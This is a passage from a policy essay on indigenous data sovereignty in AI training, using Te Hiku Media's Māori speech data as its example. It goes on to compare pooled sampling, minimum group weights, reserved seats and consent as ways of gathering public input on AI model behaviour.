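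The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance do not themselves bind companies. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples advises states and companies to follow a people's own rules where they exist, and to treat CARE as a baseline where they don't. The Saami Council adopted its own rules, based on CARE, in 2024.

Te Hiku Media, a charitable broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, began acting on similar ideas before the principles came out. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record themselves reading sentences. About 2,500 people supplied more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku used the recordings to build its own speech recognition software. It turned down an American company that wanted to buy the data. Its licence lets others use the data only with permission and for the benefit of Māori. It has since developed a language tool, which the Expert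 Mechanism says is used mainly by indigenous radio stations for their own content.

Te Hiku's refusal did not keep the Māori language out of other companies' products. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition model it released in 2022, on nearly 1,400 hours of internet audio labelled as Māori. Te Hiku could control the recordings people had entrusted to it, but not what was already online.

The case for sharing data is that global assistants may serve Māori speakers badly if they have little good data to learn from. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, rejects sharing data in exchange for better assistants, and warns in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) that companies would sell Māori knowledge back to Māori. Her community is considering how to recover data about its land and water and store it on that land. Other speakers might gladly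 accept the exchange, and Te Hiku, which belongs to five tribes, cannot refuse it for all Māori. But Te Hiku needs no wider mandate to withhold recordings that people gave to it.

A right of consent would require developers to honor such refusals. It suits material that plainly comes from one people, such as recordings, sacred stories or medicinal knowledge. It should not extend to all model output about a people, because leaders could then block criticism of themselves, and Georgia and Abkhazia could each forbid the other's account of the same war. For descriptions of a people, a right to submit corrections and receive an answer would be safer.

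Consent also has to come before training, since developers cannot easily remove particular material from a finished model. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues for writing participation rights into contracts, procurement rules or regulation instead of relying on voluntary consultation. International efforts are much weaker so far. AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026) reports that UNESCO, Microsoft and the research group The GovLab held a meeting in September 2026 that promoted "data commons", in which communities set the terms for using their data. The programme attached to it is not binding and supports five or six indigenous-led projects for six months.

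### Choosing between the designs

| | Who speaks | Safety | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled sample | Individuals, for themselves | Answers can be anonymous | Unlikely if interviewers choose people at random |
| Minimum weight | Individuals, within groups that someone else has listed | People must reveal which group they belong to | People may belong to several groups, and groups gain by splitting |
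| Reserved seats | A few delegates | Delegates are visible | Easy to check among 150 people |
| Consent | A people's own institutions | Leaders may face pressure to agree | Rival institutions may each claim the right |

Open online enrolment would change the entry for pooled samples, because organizers would then need proof of personhood.

Pooled sampling is the fairest starting point for general questions, such as how cautious an assistant should be about medical advice. But it has no good way to handle questions that affect one group much more than others, such as how a model should respond to people without identity papers. A minimum weight for each group would help a little, but it requires a contested list of groups and invites manipulation. Reserved seats would probably help more, because delegates can raise problems that the survey missed. Requiring consent gives the most protection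 to peoples with their own institutions and the least to stateless people, who mostly lack shared institutions.

Oversampling each group and publishing its results separately would require much less agreement than any of the other changes. Interviewing 385 people from each of 20 groups means 7,700 interviews, between seven and eight times as many as OpenAI conducted in 2025. Some would take place in camps and remote villages and cost far more than an online survey, but a large AI company could afford this. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in public feedback of this kind. OpenAI could also promise to give written reasons whenever it rejects something that most members of a group wanted.
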